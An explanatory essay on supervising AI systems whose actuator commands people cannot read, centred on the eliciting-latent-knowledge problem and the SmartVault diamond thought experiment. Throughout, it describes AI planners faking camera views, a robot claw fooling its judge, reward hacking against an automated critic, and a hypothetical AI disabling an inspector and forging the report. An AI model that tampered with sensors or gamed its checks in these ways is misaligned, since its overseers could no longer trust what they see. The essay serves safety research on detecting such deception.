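# Human-readable reports of an AI's world model when people cannot follow its actions

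## Why people cannot follow actions spread over many actuators

AI systems now run machines with dozens of actuators, including humanoid robots, cooling systems and experimental fusion reactors. Actuators are the parts that carry out the system's commands, which are numbers such as a target angle for each joint, an opening for each valve or a voltage for each magnet coil. A supervisor, who may be one person or a team, has to judge whether the actions are acceptable, but usually cannot tell from the numbers what will happen. The system may have learned facts that would show whether the actions are acceptable, for example that a camera has stopped showing the real room. AI safety researchers are looking for ways to make the system report such facts in words the supervisor understands.

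*WB-WAM* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that controls a walking humanoid robot with two many-jointed hands. At each step the model outputs 72 numbers: target positions for 29 body joints, three numbers for the tilt and turning of the body, and 20 for each hand. The robot carries out 20 steps a second, so the model produces 1,440 numbers a second, and a separate loop sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. If the supervisor must approve or reject the next ten seconds of movement, the list has 14,400 numbers, and most of them give the angle of one finger joint at one moment.

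A machine's policy is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose policy may include reversing when it meets stairs. Anyone can understand that rule from one sentence. Large robots used to run on rules that engineers wrote by hand and could, with patience, read. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the humanoid robot maker Figure, reports that a neural network with 10 million parameters has replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for balance and coordination.

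### What makes the list unreadable

People cannot follow these actions partly because there are so many possible combinations. A machine with 30 actuators, each with 10 possible settings, has 10^30 combinations at every step, because each actuator multiplies the total by 10. Over 100 steps, there are 10^3000 possible sequences. A computer that had checked a billion sequences a second since the universe began, roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds ago, would have covered about 4 × 10^26 of them. The humanoid has even more possible sequences because its joints can take far more than 10 positions, and 100 steps last it only five seconds.

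The number of possible sequences does not by itself explain why people cannot follow them. A text of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 words also has 10^3000 possible versions, and people read such texts without difficulty. But the number does mean that nobody can test all the sequences in advance and keep a register of the safe ones, and a newly chosen sequence will almost never match one that anybody has seen. The supervisor therefore has to work out what a new sequence does from its parts. Readers do this with new sentences, but action sequences differ from text in this respect.

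A joint angle means little by itself, unlike a word, because the effect of each command depends on the others. Figure notes, for example, that lifting an object shifts a robot's balance and that a step forward changes what it can reach. A hip angle that kept the robot upright a moment ago may tip it over once it is carrying a load, so no single command is safe or unsafe on its own.

Researchers studying human movement faced the same difficulty long before humanoid robots existed. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* recounts two objections to the idea that the brain sets each joint and muscle separately. There are too many values to choose, and the same signal to a muscle produces different movements depending on posture and outside forces. The body avoids the first problem by using muscles in groups. According to *Coordinative structures as scale-free networks*, four to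 eight groupings account for most of the variation in the activity of its roughly 600 skeletal muscles.

Compressing the actions could help a supervisor, who might learn a handful of movement patterns instead of thousands of settings. But a compressed description is readable only if its units are familiar, and engineers design the compression to suit the controller. *HuGe* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drives a humanoid robot with 66 numbers per step. Two of them open or close the hands. The other 64 form a code that a separate, previously trained controller combines with the current state of the robot's body to produce joint commands. A person reading the 66 numbers can tell only what the hands will do. Even with a complete dictionary of the code, they could not work out the joint commands without knowing the state of the body.

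The list is also written at the wrong level. People care whether the cup is on the shelf, and none of the humanoid's 72 numbers refers to a cup. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report that gave the problem its present form, describes a hypothetical AI guarding a diamond. The AI's model of the situation has variables ranging from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. Commands specify details close to the level of the voltage, while the supervisor asks about things like the diamond. To work out from the commands where the cup will end up, the supervisor would have to calculate how currents move joints, how joints move fingers, and how fingers move the cup.

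Designers can let people follow a robot's actions by restricting what it can do. *AnyUser* (2026) describes a household robot that chooses from a fixed set of named moves, each standing for a finite and auditable set of low-level behaviours. People can then read the log to find out why a task failed. However, the robot has fewer actions to choose from, and a developer who wants a robot to close a drawer with its hip while carrying plates may not accept that limit.

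### The same commands, two outcomes

Even a list of named moves may not let people follow the actions, because a command's effect can depend on facts that aren't in the list. Suppose a gripper holds a metal case below a rail. Motor 1 raises the case until it touches the rail, where a spring latch should catch it. Motor 2 opens the gripper. The latch is hidden inside the rail, so a person reading the list can't tell whether the case will stay up or fall.

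| Commands | Latch works | Latch is jammed open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gripper holds the case | Gripper holds the case |
| Raise only | Latch and gripper hold the case | Gripper holds the case |
| Open only | Case falls | Case falls |
| Raise, then open | Latch holds the case | Case falls |

The last row is the most important. "Raise, then open" is plain English, but the two commands either secure the case or drop it, depending on whether the latch has jammed. If one latch in twenty jams, the supervisor still faces a one-in-twenty chance of a fall, however long they study the commands. The choice of commands might suggest that the latch is working, because a system that had detected a jam and was trying to protect the case would have kept the gripper closed. But the supervisor can use that hint only by assuming that the system is trying to protect the case, when they still have to decide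 whether to trust it.

The hidden state consists of the facts that matter to the judgement but that the supervisor cannot observe directly. In the example, it is the condition of the latch. Household robots constantly have to deal with such facts. *AdaManip* (2025), a set of simulated practice tasks, includes doors, safes and microwaves whose locks give no visible sign of their state, so the robot has to pull the handle to find out. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (Mabrok, 2026) proves that a robot cannot tell by touch alone whether a part is jammed or locked by another part it has not yet noticed, because in both cases the part stays put however the robot arranges the parts it knows about. In the paper's simulated kitchens, the robot completed 98% of tasks when it knew every part and 80% when it had to rely on an image model's guesses about the parts.

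The current scene can also hide what happened earlier. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 15 tasks in which scenes that look alike call for different actions. For example, when a robot is told to repeat an operation twice, the scene may look much the same after each repetition. The best policy without a dedicated memory succeeded in 42.9% of trials on average, and one with three kinds of memory succeeded in 62.9%. A robot with memory can hold a fact that the supervisor's screen doesn't show, such as how many repetitions it has completed.

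### Judging by the sensors

Since people cannot read the commands, the obvious approach is to ignore them and look at the result. Christiano and colleagues set up their problem this way. A model predicts what the camera will show if the machine carries out a given sequence of commands, people judge the predicted pictures, and a search procedure picks a sequence whose picture they would like. The supervisor does not need to understand motors. In the latch example, people would look for a picture of the case hanging from the rail.

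But such a picture can have several causes. The latch may have caught, the gripper may still be holding the case from behind, where the camera cannot see it, or the camera may be sending an old frame. Sensor tampering is any change that makes sensors show a good outcome that has not occurred. It does not require an intruder or a broken device. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes a robot claw that people trained by judging its performance from a single camera view. The claw moved between the camera and the object, so it appeared to grasp the object when it was not holding it.

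Such coincidences are rare among ordinary faults. A broken camera usually shows noise or a black screen. Christiano and colleagues point out that making a false scene look normal takes extra work. A search for action sequences that lead to attractive pictures can do this work without anyone intending it, because a convincing fake meets the search's criterion as well as the real thing does.

Selection of this kind also does damage when the cameras work but the judge makes a mistake. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of several. An automated judge scored each attempt from eight camera frames and gave nearly the same scores for opening the wrong drawer as for opening the right one. Training with this judge raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points,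 which a developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, the latter within the margin of error. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training with the camera-based judge.

More sensors do help. A scale built into the rail would show whether the latch carries the weight of the case. But the designer has to know in advance to measure the latch, and the search will then favour sequences that produce good readings on both the camera and the scale. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but would not rely on them, partly because they think the approach may fail against sufficiently capable systems, and partly because they consider it dangerous to need ever more instruments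 to protect oneself from one's own AI.

### What a supervisor can ask for

If neither the commands nor the pictures are enough, the supervisor needs a report from the system. It could explain each command, such as why motor 1 moved 40 millimetres and not 35. An engineer repairing the machine may want this, but for the humanoid it would mean 1,440 explanations a second.

An account of the plan is much shorter: raise the case to the rail, let the latch catch it, release the gripper. Much of the research on robots that explain themselves aims to give this kind of account. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of that research, argues that an explanation should bring a person as close as possible to the robot's plan, without necessarily conveying its policy. But an account of the plan can be accurate and still leave out the decisive fact. The one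 above, for example, would be the same whether the latch worked or was jammed.

The supervisor can also ask about the resulting state, such as whether the latch will be holding the case after these commands. The answer distinguishes the two columns of the table, and it may be all the supervisor needs, because the decision to approve or reject depends on the outcome, and an explanation of the commands would only help the supervisor work that out. Christiano and colleagues make the same argument about cameras. If the system answers that the video does not show what is in the room, the supervisor can reject the sequence without learning how the deception works.

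An answer about the state covers only what the supervisor thought to ask, and it does not help anyone mend the latch. It is also limited by the information the system has, so a system that never detected the jam will wrongly answer yes. Finally, the answer has to be true, which is hard to check when the supervisor cannot see the state for themselves.

### Where an answer could come from

A truthful answer has to draw on the system's world model, which is what it has learned about how the world is and how it will change. A machine that has learned that an unsupported case falls has part of a world model. The model may be explicit, as forecasts that people can inspect, or only implicit in the system's internal computation. The humanoid of Qin and colleagues is somewhere between. It learned in training to predict future video along with its actions, but in normal operation it produces only the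 actions. What it learned about how scenes develop can still shape those actions, but the supervisor receives no forecast to inspect.

In a neural network, we can look at the activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. Suppose a network receives a camera frame and a force reading from the gripper, then computes two numbers, 0.9 and 0.2, before producing its motor commands. (Real networks compute thousands or millions.) Neither number has a label, but one of them may tend to be high when the latch has caught.

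A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen fact from such numbers. To build one for the latch, engineers would run the machine many times, inspect the latch by hand after each run, and fit a formula that predicts the inspection result from the activations. The formula might be 3 times the first activation, minus the second, minus 1. For activations of 0.9 and 0.2 it gives 1.5, which the standard logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts to an 82% probability that the latch has caught. For activations of 0.1 and 0.6 it gives −1.3, or a probability of 21%. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a more elaborate method of reading activations to detect and name failures in working robot policies. A simple probe has to be trained on runs in which somebody could inspect the latch, and its accuracy on those runs does not guarantee that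 it will be right when nobody can check.

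## The SmartVault: a guarded diamond and two kinds of answer

In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a thought experiment by Christiano and colleagues about an AI that guards a diamond. The AI runs a building called the SmartVault, which is more complex than the latch example, with its two motors and one hidden part. The SmartVault is full of sensors and actuators, and the right combination of them can stop even very skilled robbers. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so the owner leaves them to the AI.

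A search procedure proposes sequences of actions, and the predictor forecasts the footage that should follow each one, given the footage so far. Another model, trained on people's ratings of such videos, scores the forecasts so that people don't have to watch them all. The building then carries out the sequence with the best score. Only the ratings depend on human judgement. Nobody has to label the predictor's training data, because the footage the camera later records shows whether each forecast was right.

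For simplicity, the building commits to all its actions in advance. A real system would act, observe the results and plan again. Christiano and colleagues expect this to complicate the planning but not the underlying problem.

### How the search picks a fake

Suppose a robber is on the way. Plan A closes a steel shutter over the back door. Plan B leaves the door open and covers the camera's view with a printed picture of the diamond on its pedestal. The predictor is accurate, so it forecasts much the same video for both plans. The raters like both videos, and the search has no other information that would favor plan A. Plan B may even score higher if plan A's video shows the robber rattling the shutter and the raters dislike seeing that.

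The choice then depends on how many plans of each kind the search finds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,100 plans tie for the best score, of which 100 protect the diamond and 1,000 fake the picture. A random pick among them is a fake 91% of the time. In the discussion that ARC hosted, Christiano gave a reason to expect many fakes: faking a picture is about equally hard whatever it shows, while producing the real result gets harder as the task becomes more demanding. A reader objected that the diamond starts out safe, so the AI has little to gain from tampering. Christiano replied that guarding it also gets harder as the robbers become more sophisticated. He did not know whether that difficulty eventually levels off, or whether it would do so above or below the difficulty of tampering.

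An AI that can fake sensor readings could also fake a human inspector's report. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

### What the predictor has to represent

In plan B, the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show once it no longer shows the room. It could hardly do so without taking the screen into account. Christiano and colleagues make this argument more precise by supposing the predictor is a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. For each node, it gives the probability of every value, given the values of the nodes that point to it. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the nodes for the footage so far and the planned actions, works out the probabilities of all the other nodes together, and reads off the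 node for the coming footage.

A net for plan B needs only a few nodes. Suppose the screen has a 95% chance of dropping into place, and the robber, finding the door open, has an 80% chance of taking the diamond, whether or not the screen is there. The video shows a diamond if the screen is in place or the diamond is still on its pedestal, so the chance that it shows one is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 96%. Without a node for the screen, the net would predict a diamond in the video only if the diamond were still there, and the forecast would drop to 20%. Such a predictor would do badly on any recording in which something had covered the camera. Training therefore favours a predictor with some component that represents the screen.

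The argument is weaker for the theft itself. If the robber's chance of success were 10% instead of 80%, the forecast would rise only from 96% to 99.5%, because the screen hides the pedestal in nearly every case. Keeping track of the diamond therefore improves the predictor's forecasts only slightly, much less than keeping track of the screen does.

Christiano and colleagues expect a trained model to mix many kinds of reasoning, some of it crude, and they do not claim that real neural networks are Bayes nets. But they argue that nothing rules out a predictor that works like a Bayes net at least some of the time, so a method meant to get honest answers from any predictor must work on this one too. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honest answers easier to get.

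### From positions to "in the vault"

The reporter is a second output attached to the predictor. Both outputs use the same computation, which works out what is going on. The first output then produces video, while the reporter answers questions. According to a later review of ARC's report, some readers wondered whether the reporter would need to be superintelligent to interpret a superintelligent predictor. In the intended design, the reporter only has to convert what the predictor has already worked out into terms that people use, although the conversion may be complicated.

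Christiano and colleagues treat people's picture of the situation as another Bayes net. One of its nodes might be the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may have no such node. It might instead have a node for each position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that point. This is a simple ontology mismatch, a difference between the basic concepts that the AI and people use to model the world.

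To translate, the reporter goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, then checks which human description fits. Suppose the vault is 10 metres long, 8 wide and 4 high, with one corner at (0, 0, 0). A diamond at (5, 4, 1) is within all three limits, so the human node takes the value "inside the SmartVault". A diamond at (62, 15, 1) is outside, because 62 is more than the vault's length of 10. To check "inside a robber's pack", the reporter must first find the robber and the pack, since a pack has no fixed coordinates, and then compare the pack's position with the diamond's.

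When the predictor is uncertain, the reporter adds up the probabilities of all the positions inside the vault. For plan B, the total is 20% before anyone sees the video. If the video shows a diamond, the total rises to 0.20/0.96, or about 21%, because this rules out the 4% of cases in which the camera would have shown an empty pedestal.

Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say in general what the translating functions should be, or even why they should exist, although translation looks routine in the example. They hope that both nets predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so that one could in principle translate from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human net.

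### The direct translator and the human simulator

A reporter that works this way, by converting the AI's own model of the situation into human concepts, is a direct translator. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the same evidence. It takes only the footage, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and does the rest of its reasoning in the human Bayes net.

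Raters who can't follow the actions might give the diamond a 90% chance of surviving the robbery and allow a 0.1% chance that a convincing picture is covering the camera. When the video shows a diamond, their confidence that it is really there rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001), or 99.99%. The human simulator gives the same figure.

| | Plan A: shutter closes | Plan B: screen drops, door stays open |
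|---|---|---|
| Video | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond on pedestal |
| What happens | Diamond stays at (5, 4, 1) | Robber carries it to (62, 15, 1) |
| Direct translator: chance that it is in the vault | 100% | 21% |
| Human simulator: chance that it is in the vault | 99.99% | 99.99% |

In plan A nothing covers the camera, so when the video shows the diamond, the direct translator reports that it is there. Both reporters are right about plan A, and an owner who tested them only on such plans could not tell them apart. The table can include its second row only because the vault is imaginary and its inventor decides where the diamond goes. A real owner who saw the video from plan B would not have that row to check against, which also makes it hard to train the right reporter.

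*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that a "human simulator" is a reporter that reasons for itself from the evidence, much as a person would, instead of looking up the answer in the predictor, and that the name wrongly suggests it is trying to please its audience. (ELK, eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows about facts its questioners cannot see.) A reporter that reasons for itself in ways unlike a person's might also fail on hard questions, because it too has learned only from questions that people could answer. The predictor has learned from camera footage, so its knowledge isn't limited to what people can label.

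If that is right, the reporter gives the wrong answer about plan B because of which parts of the predictor it uses. Even a reporter that was trying to tell the truth would answer 99.99% if it never used the part that represents the screen.

### When a model counts as knowing

A wrong answer is a failure of the reporter only if the AI had the means to give a better one. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask for a reporter that never gives an answer the AI unambiguously knows to be worse than another. They have no formal definition of "knows" and don't expect one until somebody solves the problem. Instead, they list conditions that together make it very hard to deny that the AI knew.

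The question has to be plainly about something in the outside world, its true and false answers have to be very different, and that thing has to have visible effects that people roughly understand. The AI also has to know how people use the words in the question well enough to predict what they would say about imaginary cases.

The other conditions concern how the AI uses the fact. The fact has to matter to the task the AI is trained on. Some feature of the AI's computation has to track the fact reliably, and this tracking has to improve the AI's performance on the task. Finally, in the case at hand, the AI's output has to score much better in the real world than it would if the false answer were true.

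Plan B shows why that last condition matters. Developers often score a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. The predictor gave 96% to a visible diamond and 4% to an empty pedestal. With the screen, the camera shows a diamond and the forecast scores 0.04. Without it, the camera would probably have shown an empty pedestal, and the forecast would have scored 3.2. The predictor's success depends on the screen, so it meets the condition for the question "Is something covering the camera?"

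Knowing whether the diamond is in the vault does not improve the predictor's forecast, because behind the screen the diamond can stay or go without changing the video. The forecast scores 0.04 either way. Christiano and colleagues use a different example, in which the AI replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. The predictor then has to work out that the object on the pedestal is a replacement, which it could hardly do without representing the removal of the original. They also do not regard their conditions as necessary, so a predictor that fails one of them might still represent where the diamond is. But an owner who asks only about the diamond is relying on information that the predictor may well not keep, and would do better to ask about the camera as well.

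### Questions with a plain answer

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to what they call narrow questions. A narrow question must already mean something to the person who asks it, and the right answer must be clear to anyone who understands what happened. A robber who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original has clearly stolen it. If someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, people may disagree about whether it is still the same diamond, and the reporter does not have to settle the dispute.

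In her replies to readers in the ARC discussion, Cotra explained that the robber may use technology that no human could understand, even with the AI's help, as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone. Xu described the right answer, roughly, as the one people would give if their sensors were working as intended.

The reporter has to correctly report whether things look normal for the normal reason. Suppose a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05, but somebody replaced it in between with a carefully matched copy. The reporter would be plainly wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. Christiano and colleagues would accept a much less informative answer, for example that the resemblance is due to chance or to something beyond the questioner's understanding. The supervisor would not learn what happened from such an answer, but would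 learn that the ordinary explanation is false.

The same test separates two answers that a man called Bob might give. Suppose he is asked for a number between 1 and 10 and says 7 because tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards it. The reporter can still say "it was random", because people have no more detailed explanation that the machines would contradict. Now suppose he is asked for the capital of France and says Paris. People would explain this by saying that he learned it and remembers it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers and now supplies the answer, that explanation is false, and the reporter must not give it.

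Charlie Steiner, a reader who took part in ARC's discussion, doubted that anyone could separate plain questions from the quirks of human judgement so neatly. He argued that what counts as the same diamond depends on how people think about diamonds, and that a search through many plans will tend to find cases where the details of their thinking matter. Christiano answered that he was concerned with unambiguously bad answers, and that the best way to examine the worry would be a concrete case where people might reasonably disagree but the wrong answer would be catastrophic. Steiner replied that people sometimes make catastrophic judgements themselves, and that pressure on an AI's proposals might favour ones that exploit this.

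A supervisor choosing between plans can partly answer Steiner by treating an unclear case as a reason to reject the plan. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about people's safety: if it has become debatable whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. This rule would reject some harmless but unusual plans, and it gives no protection when people are confident but mistaken, the case that troubled Steiner.

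### Using the answers to choose a plan

With a reporter, the raters judge each plan by its video and the reporter's answers to their questions. For plan B, they ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and whether the camera shows the room. If the reporter answers no to either question, they reject the plan. The search can still try the same range of plans, but faking the camera's view no longer improves a plan's rating.

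How much this helps depends on how often the reporter makes mistakes. The 1,100 plans with equally attractive videos include 1,000 fakes and 100 real defences. If the reporter exposes 99% of the fakes and approves all the real defences, 10 fakes remain among 110 plans, and a random pick is a fake 9% of the time. Reducing that to about 1% would require exposing 99.9% of the fakes. A human simulator would expose none of the fakes that fool people, so the figure would stay at 91%. Since the search now favours plans that produce reassuring answers, it will also tend to find fakes that the reporter wrongly approves.

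The raters can't simply ask how good a plan is, because that is not a narrow question, and over a long enough period people may not yet have the concepts to judge the answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people could judge only the near future and leave the rest to their later selves. I might compare two versions of myself tomorrow, one if the AI locks the door and one if it doesn't. If one of them has missed a meal, I would rather let the other make the next decision. That person then chooses whom to trust for the day after, and so on along a chain of people who, with luck, grow wiser. The AI picks the action it predicts the last person in the chain would approve of. It doesn't need to know in detail what that person will want, as long as it keeps people safe and their options open in the meantime.

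The scheme's narrow questions cannot expose every manipulation. Someone might see a ten-second advertisement, chosen with great skill, and five years later devote their life to making paperclips, though nothing looked wrong on any single day. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing the person with the versions of themselves who would have seen other advertisements. If nearly all of those versions think a life of making paperclips is a bad outcome, the AI should not count this person's approval in its favour.

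Wei Dai, another reader, asked in the ARC discussion why this would not also filter out a friend's good arguments. Christiano agreed that it would, unless the person had specifically wanted to hear them. The method protects people from being changed in ways they didn't choose, but it cannot distinguish good arguments from manipulation.

### When the planner knows more than the predictor

The reporter reads the predictor, but the search chooses the plan, and whoever makes a plan can know things about it that a checker cannot discover. In another context, Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person who writes a text and encrypts it. The writer knows what it says, but an equally clever observer might need an impossibly long time to work it out. A planner could likewise include a step for a purpose that the predictor could not work out. The reporter would then describe the predictor's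 model accurately and still miss the tampering.

In the basic version of the SmartVault, the planner has no such knowledge. It can be a brute-force search that tries one sequence after another and keeps the one with the best-rated video. It judges sequences using only the predictor and the model of the raters' preferences. The search could still find a plan that the predictor models incorrectly, for example by treating successful tampering as successful protection. In the discussion with ARC's readers, Christiano thought this was probably not a serious problem. Successful tampering depends on different details from successful protection, so a search guided by a predictor that confused the two would be unlikely to get the details of the tampering right. He added that he might be missing something.

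That reply does not cover a learned planner. Few developers would search by brute force through all the action sequences that a machine with many actuators can produce. Christiano and colleagues suggest learned policies and learned rules for guiding the search as more realistic choices, and they accept that each is a new model whose knowledge somebody would have to elicit. They say the problem applies almost unchanged to any system that has acquired useful knowledge through training, including a policy that acts without an explicit predictor. The objection is therefore sound for a learned planner, and the remedy is to let the reporter read the planner too. A designer could make this easier by building the planner, predictor and reporter on one shared network. The conditions for knowledge would still apply, with success at planning in place of success at forecasting.

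### When the predictor stops tracking the room

Even a predictor that models every step of plan B may stop tracking the diamond. If the screen will stay up permanently, the diamond's position can never affect the video again, so the predictor can drop it without losing accuracy. It might even reuse the diamond's old variable to represent the picture on the screen. A direct translator would then read "diamond on pedestal" from that variable and report that the diamond was in the vault, even though a robber had taken it.

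A reader raised a version of this objection in the ARC discussion. He argued that if the predictor treats a permanently faked scene the same way as a real one, it no longer knows the difference. Christiano answered that the AI knows about the tampering because it caused it, and had to reason about how the fake would work in order to predict the change from one scene to the other. The AI has this knowledge when the screen drops, even if it no longer has it an hour later. An owner who asks about every stage of the plan can therefore catch tampering that a question about the final state would miss.

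Christiano was not sure that this would always be enough. He worried that the steps before the tampering might look innocent to people and start from many different situations, so nothing would stand out. The reader pointed out that a perfect, permanent fake is also hard to maintain, because something in the outside world might one day disconnect it, and an accurate predictor would have to allow for that. Christiano agreed that tampering that never leaves a sign is rather unrealistic and that more realistic kinds should be easier to catch, but he did not see how to turn this into a reliable test.

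A plan can also delegate the job to another AI. Suppose plan C builds an AI more capable than the first to make sure that the camera always shows a diamond. The predictor can forecast the video confidently without modeling how the new AI will do this, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without predicting the champion's moves. The predictor may not represent whether anyone will steal the diamond, in which case the reporter has no answer to translate.

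Christiano thought delegation made the problem harder but also gave researchers the second AI's reasoning to draw on. If the first AI predicts the second by following its reasoning in detail, researchers could apply the methods for eliciting knowledge to the second AI's beliefs as the first represents them. If the first AI reasons about the second only in general terms, he hoped to train it to give the answers that detailed reasoning would have led to, as far as it could work them out. He thought an AI's predictions about its own future actions would need the same treatment, because an AI rarely works those out in detail either.

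Until somebody finds such a method, the owner can ask whether an earlier step in the plan creates anything that could change what the camera shows. The predictor has to represent the new AI to forecast the video, so this question has an answer even when the question about the diamond does not. Rejecting every plan that gets a yes makes the owner safer from plan C, but it also rules out any honest plan that needs a capable assistant with access to the cameras.

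## Attempts to train an honest reporter for the SmartVault

The owner of the SmartVault needs a training method that produces a direct translator rather than a human simulator, which repeats what viewers would believe. Christiano and colleagues look for one through a game with two roles. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker then describes a situation in which the method would fail, specifying how the predictor and the people model the world and which bad reporter the training could produce. The builder can argue that the situation is impossible or that training would still find the good reporter, but otherwise has to propose another method.

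The breaker can describe an unlikely situation, as long as it is consistent and the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer when the predictor has the right one. The builder's method for training the AI with its reporter must take only slightly more computation than training the AI without one, because developers would be tempted to skip a method that needed much more.

### Why a single failure counts

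Christiano and colleagues drop a method after one counterexample because they fear that one that works on AI of about human ability could stop working soon after AI passes that level. If progress is fast, researchers might get little warning and have no time to find a replacement. Working on paper also lets them examine many methods in the time it would take to run one experiment.

Real systems may be much easier to deal with than the counterexamples. The predictor has to understand the situation anyway, so translating that understanding may be the most natural way for a reporter to answer. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible, and *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement from early 2022, concedes that the counterexamples may never come up in practice. Other optimists expect to manage for a while with weaker AIs, whose work people can divide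 into pieces small enough to check, and hope those AIs will help find a lasting solution.

The objection is right that a counterexample shows only that a method can fail, not how often it would, so a method that loses the game may still be worth using. ARC plays the game anyway because nobody knows how advanced AI will behave in situations unlike its training. In a 2024 overview of its research, ARC explained that it assumes the worst about such unknowns when a method depends on them, instead of extrapolating from today's systems.

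### Better training data

The builder's first proposal is to train the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI runs the building, so people can follow everything it does. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but clumsily enough for them to notice. They answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The builder hopes the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI takes over.

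A direct translator and a human simulator would both get all these questions right, so training could produce either. If people make mistakes, the human simulator has an advantage because it copies them. Christiano and colleagues think developers could deal with this by penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, and by training an AI critic to point out where a person's judgement might be mistaken. If 10,000 examples were enough to learn the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do little harm. For the rest of the game, they therefore assume perfect labels and ask whether even those would be enough.

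The builder next puts a trusted person in charge of the actuators. This operator tries to fool human observers, then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses flaw 9. An observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that copies the observer now gives the wrong answer about the camera, while a direct translator gives the right one.

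A more thorough human simulator would also get it right. It could check all one hundred flaws, as a patient observer might, and find that the operator used number 9. It would miss only tampering that the predictor had also missed, which a direct translator would miss too. But suppose the SmartVault's AI later finds an attack based on physics that nobody knows, in which a certain pattern of transistor activity corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The predictor models the effect, so a direct translator would report the tampering. The human simulator would check its hundred flaws, find none in use and answer that the camera is fine.

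AI assistants could help people learn the missing physics by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results. The operator could then use the transistor attack during training and label it correctly. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep such assistants honest, including debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work.

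The breaker answers that teaching people what the predictor learned may take far more computation than training the predictor did. The predictor learned through gradient descent, the standard procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and a future version that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train. With limited computation, people might learn only some of the new physics. A human simulator that used everything they had learned would still miss an attack that relied on the rest.

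The builder can try to avoid the need for explanations by using a speculative method called imitative generalisation. This method searches through many possible changes to people's own Bayes net, estimates how well people would predict the video after adopting each change, and keeps the best one. People would adopt the new net without having to discover it themselves. An operator using the new net could understand and label the transistor attack.

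### Ontology mismatch

This works only if the new net still contains the things people want to ask about. The builder hopes the new net will add transistors and keep "diamond" and "robber", but the net that predicts the video best may have no nodes for either. The old names may also remain but stand for different things, which is worse if nobody notices. People could then forecast the video very accurately and still be unable to tell from their own model whether the diamond was in the vault.

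Some mismatches could be much harder to resolve than the one between coordinates and "in the vault". For example, an AI might forecast events in a society from general principles that don't refer to individuals' beliefs or wishes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy cases, in which parts of the AI's model don't correspond to any concept people would recognise. They observe that large language models contain some structure that researchers can recognise and a good deal that they can't.

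People might still learn to read an unfamiliar net. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program. Discovering its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but if we could watch the program run, we might match its parts to familiar objects within a few years. The right match might be obvious once we found it. However, Christiano and colleagues could not say how people would recognise the right match for every possible net. Without a way to recognise it, a search for a match may find the human simulator again.

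They called this problem ontology identification and spent most of their report on it. They were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Much of the rest might come from predictors that learn or make plans internally, and they had only rough ideas for handling these.

### Penalising complexity

Since two reporters can give the same answers in training and different ones later, the builder can also look at how each one works. Training normally minimises the reporter's errors, and the builder adds a penalty for a feature that a human simulator should have and a direct translator should lack. With perfect labels, neither reporter makes errors, so training should favour the one with the lower penalty.

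One natural approach is to penalise complex reporters. A human simulator has to contain everything people know about how the world works, while a direct translator needs only a mapping from each human concept to its representation in the predictor. That mapping is shorter if the predictor is simple, but it can grow with no obvious limit as the predictor gets larger.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change at each step according to three fixed rules. In their version, the predictor models every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each block of the grid, and they interpret the changing counts as objects that move, flicker or stay still. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object. The human simulator has to store how people expect the objects to behave,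 and this description grows more slowly than the patterns do.

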